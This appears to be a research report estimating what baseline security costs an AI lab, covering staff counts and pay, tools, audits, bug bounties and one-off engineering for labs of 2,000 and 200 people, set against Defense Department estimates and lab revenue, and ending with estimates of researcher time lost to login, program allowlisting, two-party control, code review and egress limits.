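**Supplier review** matters because weak suppliers can give attackers an easy way in. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), a Chinese article about hiring at AI labs, describes how the security company Cathedral tested Anthropic by attacking the outside software it used for personnel, customer records and IT. Within 12 hours, Cathedral's AI agents had reached meeting notes, salaries and internal messages about Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic said the intrusion reached only a limited set of systems and no weights or code. A lab that takes on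 four new suppliers a week and spends 15 hours checking each needs one and a half full-time people for those checks, plus more time to recheck existing suppliers.

Compliance staff mostly serve customers, who want to see security certificates before they hand over data. Anthropic holds several, including SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two common standards for managing security. A software company of the same size would need most of these staff too, so they count toward the total cost of the baseline but add very little to the extra cost of being an AI lab.

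Testing may be the first security job where AI reduces the staff needed. Anthropic built an automated system that attacks the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons. In its October 2026 update, Anthropic reported that the system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons. It took one to two days, while the human contest had taken weeks or months. Breaking a filter is a different task from breaking into a network, but a similar tool for networks would let a small team test far more often. It would probably also find more flaws, giving the teams that fix them more work.

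The table leaves out the specialists described in *Team Pillars* who secure firmware and operating systems on Anthropic's servers. A lab that rents all its machines leaves most of this work to the cloud company, but a lab that runs its own data centres needs these specialists and more guards.

A small lab needs a larger share of its staff in security because each job has a minimum size, although one person can do two jobs. A 200-person lab that buys its monitoring from an outside firm might have three people for cloud security, two each for identity, code and incident response, and one each for laptops and compliance. One more person could handle both suppliers and insiders, and a head of security would bring the team to 13, or 6.5% of staff. Staffing one round-the-clock monitoring seat in-house would add five people, bringing the team to 18, or 9%. Anthropic's range of 5 to 10% seems about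 right for a lab of a few hundred people, while a lab of several thousand could probably meet the same standard with less than 5%.

### What these people earn

The best current pay figures are for investigators and threat specialists, the posts that have drawn the most press attention. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, cites the workforce data company Revelio Labs, which found that most counterintelligence jobs at firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia pay $200,000 to $500,000. Counterintelligence means finding and stopping people who spy on an organization. Huxiu gives details from individual advertisements:

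| Post | Requirements | Advertised pay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, insider risk investigator (early 2024) | 3 years' experience | $140,000–$275,000 |
| OpenAI, senior global security investigator (2026) | 8 years' experience, US security clearance | $230,400–$500,000, plus equity and bonus |
| Anthropic, threat intelligence engineer (2026) | 5 years' experience, deep knowledge of a state or advanced criminal hacking group | $320,000–$405,000 |

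The midpoint of OpenAI's salary range rose by three-quarters between the two advertisements, from about $208,000 to $365,000. The newer post is much more senior, so the increase doesn't show how pay for the same work changed. Both 2026 posts have a midpoint close to $365,000, which is a reasonable salary for an experienced specialist at a leading lab.

That figure is probably too high as an average for the whole team. Companies of every kind employ people to manage laptops and prepare audits, and those jobs don't require years of experience with foreign hackers. Senior security engineers can move to other engineering jobs at the same lab, so their pay has to keep up with the pay for those jobs. An average salary of $250,000 to $350,000, plus stock and benefits, seems plausible for a leading lab. For a team of 95, total salaries would be $9.5 million a year higher at the top of that range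 than at the bottom.

### Counterintelligence hires mostly serve another goal

Revelio's data, which Reuters compiled and Ma reports, is the most recent evidence on security hiring at the labs:

| Hires for counterintelligence | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | not given | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | not given | not given | 16 |

These figures are yearly hires, not team size, and some of the people hired may have left. The figures also depend on how Revelio classifies job titles.

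Some of these staff should not be counted in the cost of stopping criminals. In *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, Constantin (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and that Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. Constantin describes both as defences against state espionage. The job requirements fit this description, since a clearance is useful for working with government agencies on foreign spies, but a lab hardly needs one to find out why an employee copied files before joining a rival.

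Some of the work does belong to the baseline. Huxiu describes an Anthropic job ad for a threat intelligence engineer that covers advanced criminal gangs as well as states. The engineer turns reports about attackers into detection rules and searches laptops, cloud systems and logins for signs of a break-in, which helps against both kinds of attacker. OpenAI's senior investigator also reviews suppliers. Constantin reports that Anthropic warned investors that people apply for jobs under false identities. A careful identity check at hiring is cheap and works against criminals too.

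The job advertisements don't separate the two purposes, so any split is a guess. The table allows four people for insider risk in its middle column and eight in its high column. Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence in less than a year and 56 over three years. Even if Anthropic is several times larger than the lab in the table, most of these posts probably go beyond the baseline. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, after all, does not cover states that target the company or insiders who can reach the weights.

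Ma reports that Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs Insite Risk Management, told Reuters that demand exceeds the supply of people with relevant experience. Huxiu reports him as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot fill their posts, but Ma quotes him as saying that AI firms have already "snapped up a lot of security talent". The labs seem to be hiring these people at high pay, and the shortage may affect other employers more.

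According to Huxiu, labs pay these prices because people learn this work almost only in intelligence agencies and the police, so the labs have to recruit from them. This constraint applies much less to the baseline team. Banks, cloud companies and software firms all train people to manage logins, configure networks and review code, so a lab that pays well can recruit from a large pool. The hardest baseline posts to fill are probably in cloud and cluster security, where the engineer also has to understand how researchers train models.

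A lab that pursues both goals still has to divide its security staff between them. In May 2026 Anthropic postponed part of a research project on extreme security, including isolated networks, by four and a half months to put the resources into general hardening. Its revenue was growing many times over at the time, which suggests that skilled people were scarcer than money.

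## A worked security budget for a lab of 2,000 people

A lab's yearly security bill has four parts:

*yearly bill = (employees × security share × fully loaded cost) + (employees × tools per employee) + fixed costs + (one-off engineering ÷ 3)*

Tools per employee include login keys and laptop software, which the lab buys for each new hire. Fixed costs, such as outside tests, depend little on headcount. One-off engineering means building controls such as two-party control and egress limits. Dividing its cost by three spreads it over three years, on the assumption that a fast-changing lab has to rebuild its controls about that often. The formula leaves out friction, the time researchers lose to the controls.

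Only a few of these inputs are based on published figures. The rest are rough assumptions, labeled in the tables so that readers can replace them.

### Staff

At Anthropic's published 5-10% of employees, and an assumed cost of $0.6 million to $1 million for each security employee, the yearly staff bill is:

*low: 2,000 × 5% × $0.6 million = $60 million*

*high: 2,000 × 10% × $1 million = $200 million*

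The middle estimate uses 6%, or 120 people, because Anthropic's actual share was near the bottom of that range. The fully loaded cost per person is estimated at $800,000: $300,000 in salary, $300,000 in stock, and $200,000 for benefits, payroll taxes, recruiting and office space. The total is $96 million.

The US Defense Department has published hourly rates that give a rough check on these costs. In a rule on contractor security in the Federal Register (2024), it priced an outside security specialist at $260.28 an hour, or about $541,000 for a year of 2,080 hours. A lab that pays heavily in stock could easily exceed that. The Department's rate for a senior in-house IT specialist, including overhead, is $116.87 an hour, or $243,000 a year. At that rate, the same 120 people would cost $29 million. About 70% of the middle staff bill therefore comes from paying security engineers at AI lab rates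 instead of the Department's in-house rate.

### Tools for each employee

All the prices in this table are assumed.

| Yearly cost per employee | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware keys | $30 | $40 | $60 |
| Laptop protection, management and allowlisting | $200 | $350 | $600 |
| Login and permission software | $100 | $200 | $400 |
| Email filtering and security training | $50 | $150 | $300 |
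| Background checks | $20 | $60 | $140 |
| **Total** | **$400** | **$800** | **$1,500** |
| **For 2,000 people** | **$0.8 million** | **$1.6 million** | **$3 million** |

The middle figure for hardware keys is based on two $60 keys per person, including a spare, replaced every three years. The cost of background checks depends on the number of hires. If the lab hires 500 people a year and each check costs $240, it spends $120,000 a year, or $60 for each of its 2,000 employees.

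### Fixed costs

| Yearly cost, $ million | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log storage and search | 0.73 | 2.74 | 7.30 | Assumed |
| Outside attack tests | 0.42 | 1.67 | 3.33 | Published hourly rate, assumed hours |
| Certification audits | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.42 | Published price, assumed number |
| Bug bounties | 0.40 | 1.34 | 3.36 | Published top rates, assumed number |
| Office guards | 0.44 | 1.31 | 2.62 | Assumed |
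| Computing for AI code review and alert sorting | 0.50 | 2.00 | 6.00 | Assumed |
| **Total** | **2.59** | **9.27** | **23.03** | |

**Logs.** The middle estimate is 5 terabytes of logs a day at $1.50 a gigabyte, which includes making the logs searchable. The low estimate is 2 terabytes at $1, and the high estimate is 10 terabytes at $2. Most of the volume comes from servers, so a lab that runs unusually many of them could go well above the high estimate unless it filters what it keeps.

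An attack test by five outside specialists over eight weeks takes 1,600 hours, which costs about $416,000 at the Defense Department's rate for such specialists. The low estimate includes one test a year. The middle estimate includes two and the high estimate four, both at double the rate because elite testers charge more than ordinary consultants.

AI is changing what a lab gets for this money. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that researchers from Cathedral, the company that tested Anthropic, would work with OpenAI's staff and use OpenAI's models to attack its defences. A test like this needs fewer hours of human work per flaw found but adds computing costs.

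**Audits.** The Defense Department estimates that an outside audit of a larger contractor's basic controls costs $112,345. The auditors receive $52,056, and most of the rest is the contractor's own staff time. The budget already includes staff time, so it adds only the auditors' fee, for two, four or eight audits a year. Commercial certificates may cost more or less than a defence audit, but even the high estimate of eight audits is below $500,000 a year.

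**Bug bounties** are rewards to outsiders who report flaws. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that OpenAI now pays up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT. Exceptional findings can earn a base reward of up to $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses. The middle estimate assumes that the lab pays these maximum amounts for 20 critical flaws and two exceptional ones, plus $2,000 each for 200 lesser ones:

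*20 × $30,000 + 2 × $172,000 + 200 × $2,000 = $1.34 million*

OpenAI more than quadrupled, on average, the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws. If the lab in this example had been paying a quarter of OpenAI's new rewards, matching them would add only about $1 million a year to its costs.

Guards cost $50 an hour in all three columns. One post staffed around the clock takes 8,736 hours a year and costs about $437,000. The columns allow for one, three and six posts, respectively.

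### Building the controls

The security team does part of this work, and its pay is already in the staff bill. The one-off cost covers engineers borrowed from other teams, who know how training jobs move data and where to find the code that handles the weights. All of these figures are assumptions.

| One-off work | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-party control, engineer-years | 3 | 8 | 15 |
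| Egress limits, engineer-years | 5 | 15 | 30 |
| Signed code and separated networks, engineer-years | 2 | 7 | 15 |
| Cost of the engineers | $6 million | $24 million | $60 million |
| Equipment | $1.5 million | $6 million | $15 million |
| **Total** | **$7.5 million** | **$30 million** | **$75 million** |
| **Per year over three years** | **$2.5 million** | **$10 million** | **$25 million** |

Egress limits take half of the engineers' time because they have to map the data flows and then redesign the legitimate ones that are too large. The lab can build two-party control largely from ordinary login software. Even Anthropic had only preliminary egress limits in May 2025, so the high estimate is quite possible.

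### Bodyguards are a separate bill

Labs also pay to protect their executives. Anthropic spent $2.75 million in a year guarding its chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to the company's stock market filing (Lin, 2026, *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year*). It spent another $1.29 million on its president, Daniela Amodei. The money paid for personal guards, home security and drivers after the board decided that the two and their families faced heightened danger.

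The worked budget leaves out personal security for executives because it does nothing to stop someone from copying the weights. Including it would also make the baseline cost depend on how famous the chief executive is. Meta spent about $22.5 million protecting Mark Zuckerberg in 2025, and adding that amount would raise the middle budget by almost a fifth.

Office guards belong in the budget because they keep strangers away from laptops and network sockets as well as from people. Lin cites a Wall Street Journal report that in April 2026 a man entered the lobby of Anthropic's San Francisco office by following an employee who had swiped a badge. The man threatened an executive, but a thief could have got in the same way.

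### The total, and what moves it

| $ million a year | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 60.0 | 96.0 | 200.0 |
| Tools for each employee | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Fixed costs | 2.6 | 9.3 | 23.0 |
| One-off engineering, spread over three years | 2.5 | 10.0 | 25.0 |
| **Total** | **65.9** | **116.9** | **251.0** |

The low and high totals use the extreme value for every input, so the cost for most labs of this size is probably closer to the middle estimate. If the lab pays for all its one-off engineering in the first year, the middle estimate for that year is $137 million.

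The next table starts from the middle total and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Range | Total at the low end | Total at the high end | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security share of staff | 5% to 10% | $101 million | $181 million | $80 million |
| Fully loaded cost | $0.6 million to $1 million | $91 million | $143 million | $52 million |
| Fixed costs | $2.6 million to $23 million | $110 million | $131 million | $20 million |
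| One-off work | 10 to 60 engineer-years, plus equipment | $110 million | $128 million | $18 million |
| Tools per employee | $400 to $1,500 | $116 million | $118 million | $2 million |

The number of security staff affects the total most. Raising security's share of employees by one percentage point, or 20 people, adds $16 million a year, ten times the middle estimate for everyone's tools. The evidence on tool prices is weak, but even if tools cost three times the middle estimate, the total would rise by less than 3%.

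Staff make up 82% of the middle total, against 39% of the security budget at the ordinary companies in the 2025 survey by IANS and Artico Search. The share is higher because the lab employs far more security people and pays them more, not because its other security spending is low. The middle budget has $10.9 million for tools and fixed costs. At the survey's averages, an ordinary company with 2,000 employees and revenue of $400,000 per employee would spend about $3.4 million a year on security other than staff, about a third as much.

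### What business customers already demand

Besides certificates, customers such as banks and hospitals ask for monitored laptops, controlled logins and regular security tests by an outside firm. A lab that sells to them would need much of this budget even if nobody wanted to steal its model weights.

To separate the two, assume that a 2,000-person software company with demanding customers would employ 60 security staff, or 3%. That is close to the 56 people in the lowest staffing estimate for a lab of this size. Assume also that it would buy one ordinary attack test a year, keep half as many logs, spend half as much on AI review, and pay in full for audits, bounties and guards. It would need no strict allowlisting, two-party control over weights or egress limits. The middle budget then splits as follows:

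| $ million a year | Total | Demanded by customers anyway | Extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 96.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 |
| Tools for each employee | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Fixed costs | 9.3 | 5.7 | 3.6 |
| One-off engineering | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| **Total** | **116.9** | **55.0** | **61.9** |

On these assumptions, resisting criminals costs about $62 million a year more than satisfying customers. That figure depends heavily on the assumption that the software company needs 60 people. The extra cost would be $86 million if it needed only 30, and $38 million if it needed 90. A lab whose customers are mostly individuals with cheap subscriptions faces less pressure from them over security, so more of its security spending goes beyond what customers require.

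### The Defense Department's estimate is much lower

The same Defense Department rule includes an official estimate to compare with these sums. The rule sets up the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification programme, which sorts contractors into three levels according to the government information they handle. The second level covers 110 security requirements, and the third adds 24 tougher ones. A later rule in the Federal Register (2025) put the programme into defence contracts from 10 November 2025.

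For a larger company, the Department estimates that the third level costs $21.1 million to implement and $4.12 million a year to maintain. Spread over three years, that is:

*($21.1 million + 3 × $4.12 million) ÷ 3 = $11.2 million a year*

Audits add only about $54,000 a year. The middle budget for the lab is more than ten times as high.

Much of the gap comes from what each figure includes. The Department left out the cost of the 110 basic requirements because contracts already obliged companies to meet them by the end of 2017. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *Recapping CMMC Level 3 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025), also notes that only the third level adds new controls and therefore new costs. The fair comparison is with the lab's extra cost of $62 million, which is still five and a half times the Department's figure.

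Pay explains most of the remaining difference. The extra cost would fall from $62 million to about $23 million if the lab's extra staff and borrowed engineers cost $243,000 each, the Department's rate for a senior staff IT specialist.

The last factor of two is harder to explain. The defence rule covers only systems that handle or protect the government's information, which can be a small part of a company. The Department also assumed that larger contractors already have a full-time security team. At the Department's rate for a senior specialist, $4.12 million a year would pay for 17 people, while the worked budget adds 60. If a lab needed only 17 extra people, its extra cost at AI-lab pay would be about $28 million.

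The two estimates are much closer on the engineering. The Department's $21.1 million would pay for about 39 years of work by an outside specialist, and the middle budget assumes 30 engineer-years plus equipment. This supports the one-off figure to some extent, but it does little to support the number of permanent staff, which is still based mainly on Anthropic's count.

The official figure has weaknesses too. It is an average based on the Department's own expertise and public feedback, and many companies that commented on the draft rule thought its cost estimates were too low. It also assumes that contractors already meet the basic requirements. That is doubtful, because government inspectors had found that contractors did not meet them consistently, which was one reason for creating the programme. A contractor that had skipped the basics would have to pay for them on top of the official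 figure, and so would a young lab.

### A lab of 200 people

For a lab of 200 people, the middle estimate is 13 security staff, or 6.5% of the lab's staff, with an outside firm watching for alerts. The low and high estimates use 5% and 10%. Pay and tool prices are the same as before.

| $ million a year | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 6.0 | 10.4 | 20.0 |
| Tools for each employee | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
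| Fixed costs | 0.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| One-off engineering, spread over three years | 0.7 | 2.3 | 5.7 |
| **Total** | **7.3** | **14.9** | **31.0** |

The middle total is about $74,000 per employee, compared with $58,000 at the larger lab, because fixed costs and engineering do not shrink in proportion to headcount. Two-party control takes roughly the same design work whether 20 people or 200 ask for access to the weights. The Defense Department estimates that an outside audit costs a small company $101,752, only 9% less than it costs a large one.

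The Department's third-level estimate for a small company is $2.7 million to implement and $490,000 a year to maintain, or about $1.4 million a year over three years. This is again about a tenth of the middle budget and leaves out the basics. *Impact of CMMC Options for DIB Contractors*, a white paper on small defence contractors, puts the cost of preparing for and implementing the second level at $40,000 to more than $250,000. Adding that cost barely narrows the gap with the middle budget. Small contractors may have far fewer than 200 people, and the Department assumed that they hire outside help instead of having a full-time security team, while the lab in this example pays 13 specialists.

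### Against revenue and computing

For scale, Anthropic's revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, and it spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026), which summarizes a Reuters report on Anthropic's draft filing.

By 2026, Anthropic's revenue had overtaken its computing costs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) compares that half-year expense with revenue of $16.3 billion. With the third quarter included, computing costs were about 57% of revenue over nine months. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, puts Anthropic's revenue at $6.6 million per employee. At that rate, a 2,000-person lab would take in $13.2 billion a year.

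| The 2,000-person budget as a share of | Amount | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 revenue | $4.6 billion | 1.4% | 2.5% | 5.5% |
| Anthropic's 2025 computing | $7.33 billion | 0.9% | 1.6% | 3.4% |
| Revenue at $6.6 million per employee | $13.2 billion | 0.5% | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| Computing at 57% of that revenue | $7.5 billion | 0.9% | 1.6% | 3.3% |

The first two rows assume that Anthropic had 2,000 people in 2025. The third may understate security's share of revenue, because the $6.6 million in revenue per employee is a year's revenue divided by the latest annual headcount, which goes out of date quickly at a company hiring this fast. At half the revenue per employee, the middle budget would be 1.8% of revenue.

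These sums are small for a leading lab. Fried reports that Anthropic's payments to SpaceX for computing could reach $3.1 billion a month. At that rate, the middle annual security budget equals about 27 hours of payments on that one contract. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it.

Security would be a negligible expense for a leading lab but a substantial one for a small lab. Suppose the 200-person lab spends $100 million a year on computing and earns $50 million. The middle estimate of its security budget, $14.9 million, is 15% of its computing bill and 30% of its revenue. The shares are 7% and 15% at the low estimate, and 31% and 62% at the high estimate. The same money could pay for a noticeably larger training run, so the founders have to weigh one against the other.

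## How much researcher time the controls take

The $117 million budget for a 2,000-person lab leaves out friction. No leading lab appears to have published a measurement of it, so an estimate has to start from counting interruptions:

*work lost, in people = people affected × events per person per day × minutes lost per event ÷ 480*

An eight-hour day has 480 minutes. The minutes lost include the step itself, any wait that the person can't fill with other useful work, and the time it takes to regain concentration. If 1,000 researchers each lose ten minutes a day, they lose 2.1% of their time:

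*1,000 × 1 × 10 ÷ 480 = 20.8 people*

If each of those 21 people costs $800,000 a year, as assumed earlier for a security engineer, their work is worth $16.7 million. Many researchers cost more, so the total could be higher.

Time spent waiting is easy to overcount. A researcher who waits an hour for an approval but spends 50 minutes of it on another task loses ten minutes and some concentration, while one who has no other task that day loses the full hour.

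### Login

Everyone has to log in several times a day. The most detailed count comes from *Authentication Diary Study* (Steves, Chisnell and colleagues, 2014), in which employees of NIST, the US agency for technical standards, wrote down every login for 24 hours and were then interviewed. Of the 23 volunteers who handed in usable diaries, 16 were researchers, mostly in computing. All 23 volunteers together recorded 528 logins, an average of 23 each, including some badge checks at gates. Something went wrong in 48 of them, half the time because of a mistyped password.

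*The Great Authentication Fatigue* (Sasse, Steves and colleagues, 2014) estimated how long these logins took by adding up standard times for typing and remembering. A login took 10 seconds with a password that met the agency's rules, and about 4 seconds with a password manager. At 23 logins a day, a researcher who types passwords spends 3.8 minutes logging in. Across 1,000 researchers, that equals the working time of eight full-time staff, or about three if everyone uses a password manager.

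Lost concentration is harder to measure. Sasse and colleagues cite research in which switching tasks weakened people's focus for the next 20 to 30 minutes. Not every login can take away 20 minutes of work, because 23 logins would then use up 460 of the day's 480 minutes. Many logins come at natural breaks, such as the start of the day or the return from lunch. The disruptive ones interrupt a thought, and at NIST their most likely cause was the screen lock, which came on after 15 minutes without a keystroke or mouse movement.

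Employees avoided logins in ways that a count of logins doesn't measure. Some kept clicking "check mail" to stay logged in. Others saved up tasks that needed the same password, or put off work at home because connecting remotely took extra steps. A few refused agency laptops and were out of reach on business trips, so colleagues waited several days for answers. But several participants had expected to log in more often than they did, which suggests that people's complaints exaggerate how often a control interrupts them.

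Hardware keys can make login safer and faster. By 2016 Google had given them to more than 50,000 employees, mostly to replace one-time codes. CyberScoop reports that Google's researchers found that logging in with a key took, on average, nearly two-thirds less time than with a code sent by text message. About 3% of employees' logins with codes failed, and none with keys did. Most employees left a tiny key in the laptop and only had to touch it. Google helped design the keys, so it had an interest in a good result. The time saved also depends on the starting point, since a key is an extra step for a lab that now uses only passwords.

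*From TOTPs to Security Keys* (Lassak, Lindemann and Kowalewski, 2025) found a smaller gain at a German IT company. The study followed 34 employees through one week of logging in with passwords and codes, then four weeks with hardware keys.

| Method | Average measured time | Employees' own estimate | Satisfied with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password and code | 21.6 seconds | 26.3 seconds | 21% |
| Key unlocked with a PIN | 19.6 seconds | 14.6 seconds | 59% |
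| Key unlocked with a fingerprint | 16.5 seconds | 11.6 seconds | 70% |

The differences in measured time were not statistically significant, but employees liked the keys much better and overestimated how fast they were. The keys saved less time than at Google partly because employees had to choose a login method from an operating system prompt every time. Employees also worried that a key would break if they left it in the laptop, so they carried it around, and at least one forgot it and couldn't get into the company's intranet.

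Single sign-on, which lets one login open many services, probably saves more time than any change of login method. In the first week, the German employees logged in through the company's central system about 1.5 times per working day, which took roughly 20 seconds a day. At that rate, 1,000 researchers would together lose less than one person's working time. This excludes time spent logging in to the remote connection and to some services that still had their own logins. Employees often complained about these separate logins.

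### Program approval

Binary allowlisting delays anyone who wants to run a new program, and the delays are worst in the first days. *Implementing Application Whitelisting with Google Santa and Upvote Part 1*, by the security firm Praetorian, describes the firm's own rollout of Santa, a tool that blocks unapproved programs on Macs. Early users faced 20 or 30 approval prompts each. The number fell below five as more people joined, probably because the first users had already cleared the common programs. Many non-technical staff saw no prompts.

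Even the worst case is a small one-off cost. If 1,000 researchers each get 25 prompts and lose two minutes on each, the total is 833 hours, or about half a year's work for one person. The continuing cost depends on who can approve a program. Suppose each researcher runs into one block a week, and a request to the security team stops work for an hour:

*every block goes to the security team: 1,000 × 0.2 × 60 ÷ 480 = 25 people*

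Figma, which makes design software, lets employees approve most programs themselves. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Rolling Out Santa Without Freezing Productivity* (2026), a summary of Figma's account, employees clear over 90% of blocks this way without involving the security team. If clearing a block takes one minute and the other 10% still take an hour, the average block costs 6.9 minutes:

*employees clear 90% themselves: 1,000 × 0.2 × 6.9 ÷ 480 = 2.9 people*

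Six of those 6.9 minutes come from the few requests that still go to the security team, so answering them faster is the best way to save more time. Figma also cut the wait for an approved program to start from up to 60 seconds to about three. If 1,000 researchers each had one program blocked a week, this would save less than half of one person's work, though it also stops people from clicking on a program that still won't open.

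Self-approval gives up some protection, since a criminal who can trick an employee into running a program may also trick the employee into approving it. Figma limits the damage by applying each approval only to the approving employee's laptop, and it can set stricter rules for riskier jobs. Google has used a vote among colleagues instead. Google Cloud describes a system that tells users within minutes whether they may run a program and automatically allows software signed by makers that an administrator trusts.

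Praetorian worried that too many allowlisting prompts would push staff to run work on personal devices, which would leave the company with less control than before. AI researchers have an easier way round allowlisting, because an approved copy of the Python programming language will usually run any script they give it. They are therefore blocked less often, but the list also protects a lab less than it would a company where few people write code.

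### Two-party control

Two-party control delays few people, because most research doesn't require direct access to the weights. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that even researchers at the labs can do almost all their work through interfaces that don't give them the weights.

Suppose 50 people need direct access and each asks once a day. The person asking waits 15 minutes and takes another five to get back into the work. The approver spends three minutes on the request and also loses five minutes of concentration. Each request then costs 28 minutes:

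*50 × 1 × 28 ÷ 480 = 2.9 people*

If the approver takes an hour to respond, the loss rises to the equivalent of 7.6 people's working time. This is a serious burden on those 50 people, at about 15% of their time.

Tired approvers can defeat the control by approving requests without reading the reason. People can also ask for the longest permission available, or keep a session open after they have finished. Automatic expiry, as at Anthropic, limits how long a session stays open, but a long task may then need several approvals. A lab can shorten the wait for approval with a rota of approvers in different time zones and by approving planned work the day before. It can also design routine jobs so that software loads the weights and no employee needs access to them.

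Computers can cost far more than people when an approval comes late. Suppose a training job on 10,000 rented chips crashes at 2 a.m. and the automatic restart fails. An engineer has to inspect the saved weights, but the only available approver is asleep until 8 a.m. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, the delay costs:

*10,000 × $2 × 6 hours = $120,000*

The engineer's six hours are worth about $2,300. Keeping an approver on duty around the clock takes five people, or $4 million a year, so a lab with this cluster would need 33 such overnight delays a year to justify the expense. With 100,000 chips, each delay costs $1.2 million, and four would be enough. It is cheaper to let the analyst who already watches the alerts at night act as the second person. That analyst may not understand the repair, but can confirm who is asking and that the job really has crashed. Another option is an emergency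 bypass that triggers an alarm and a review the next day, though a thief with a stolen account could use it too.

### Code review

Extra code reviews take time from two people: the reviewer, and the author who waits to use the change. Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Time Warp*, surveyed 484 developers at Microsoft, who spent about 5% of their week on reviews. In a 40-hour week that is two hours. If the baseline requires two more reviews a week from each researcher, at 12 minutes each, reviewing time rises by a fifth:

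*1,000 × 0.4 × 12 ÷ 480 = 10 people*

A well-organized lab would probably lose less time than this, because Anthropic's extra reviews cover only some changes to sensitive code, and many researchers rarely touch that code.

Anthropic claims that its changes to code review improved security "without significantly reducing engineering velocity". Its model Claude helps with routine reviews, especially of less sensitive files and of small updates to code that a reviewer has already approved. This plausibly saves engineers time, but Anthropic published no measurement, and its wording is consistent with a slowdown of 1% or 5%. The claim covers only code review, and Anthropic said nothing comparable about allowlisting, two-party control or egress limits.

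*EngThrive* (Houck, Bozarth and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft already tracks the time from when a developer submits a change until it joins the main code, and that developers complete more work overall when this time falls. A lab could easily compare this time in the months before and after it introduced a stricter rule, and publish the figures separately for sensitive and ordinary code.

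The claim may also be less accurate now than it was in May 2025. Houck and colleagues note that AI tools lead developers to submit more changes. A rule that requires human review of each sensitive change then takes more human time. If the number of sensitive changes doubles, the loss in the example doubles to 20 people unless AI does more of the reviewing. Overloaded reviewers can keep up by approving changes they haven't read, so a lab that measures only speed may miss the problem.

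### Egress limits

An egress limit delays anyone who needs to move data out of the systems that hold the weights, for example to study an experiment's results elsewhere. Anthropic has not said how low its limits are or how many people they delay. The arithmetic of file sizes gives an idea of the trade-off:

| Speed limit | To move 50 gigabytes of results | To steal one terabyte of weights |
|---|---|---|
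| 125 megabytes a second (an ordinary gigabit connection) | 7 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 10 megabytes a second | 83 minutes | 28 hours |
| 1 megabyte a second | 14 hours | 12 days |
| 400 kilobytes an hour (RAND's example) | 14 years | 285 years |

If researchers share one limit, the delays are longer than the table shows. At one megabyte a second, the whole lab can send out only 86 gigabytes a day, which is less than two such transfers. A strict limit therefore works only if researchers stop moving large files out. The lab has to give them tools to analyse results inside the protected systems, so they need to send out only a chart or a summary.

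Until those tools exist, people will ask for exceptions. They may also split transfers into small pieces or keep their data in a less protected system from the start. If 200 people each lose an hour a week to the limits, the lab loses the work of five full-time people.

### What the delays add up to

The table below combines these examples. All the frequencies are assumptions. In the better case, the lab has single sign-on, people can approve programs themselves, and approvers answer quickly. In the worse case, people log in as often as the NIST employees did, the security team handles every blocked program, and approvers take an hour to answer. In both cases, each login takes half a minute, including an allowance for lost concentration.

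| Control | Better case | Work lost | Worse case | Work lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login | 1,000 people, 8 a day, 0.5 minutes | 8.3 people | 23 a day | 24.0 people |
| Program approval | 1,000 people, 1 a week, 6.9 minutes | 2.9 | 60 minutes each | 25.0 |
| Two-party control | 50 people, 1 a day, 28 minutes | 2.9 | 73 minutes each | 7.6 |
| Extra code review | 1,000 people, 2 a week, 12 minutes | 10.0 | 4 a week | 20.0 |
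| Egress limits | 200 people, 1 a week, 60 minutes | 5.0 | 2 a week | 10.0 |
| **Total** | | **29.1** | | **86.6** |
| **Minutes per researcher per day** | | **14** | | **42** |
| **Value at $800,000 a person** | | **$23 million** | | **$69 million** |

Friction adds about a fifth to the $117 million budget in the better case and nearly three-fifths in the worse case. The lab has the same five kinds of control in both cases, so most of the $46 million difference comes from how well it runs them. Ten engineers working only on removing delays would cost $8 million a year and would pay for themselves if they closed a fifth of the gap.

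Staff at any software company spend time logging in, so login shouldn't count as extra time spent resisting criminals. Without it, the better case comes to the working time of 21 people, or ten minutes a day per researcher. Even that may be too high, because a careful company would do some of the code review and program approval anyway.

Other habits, such as holding unnecessary meetings, waste as much time as the security controls take in the better case. Houck and colleagues studied a campaign to cut such meetings in a Microsoft division with thousands of developers. They found that uninterrupted working time rose by 2.1 hours per person per week within eight weeks, twice the rise in a control group, so the campaign itself gained roughly an hour a week, or 13 minutes a day. A lab that trims its meetings when it introduces the baseline might lose no research time overall.

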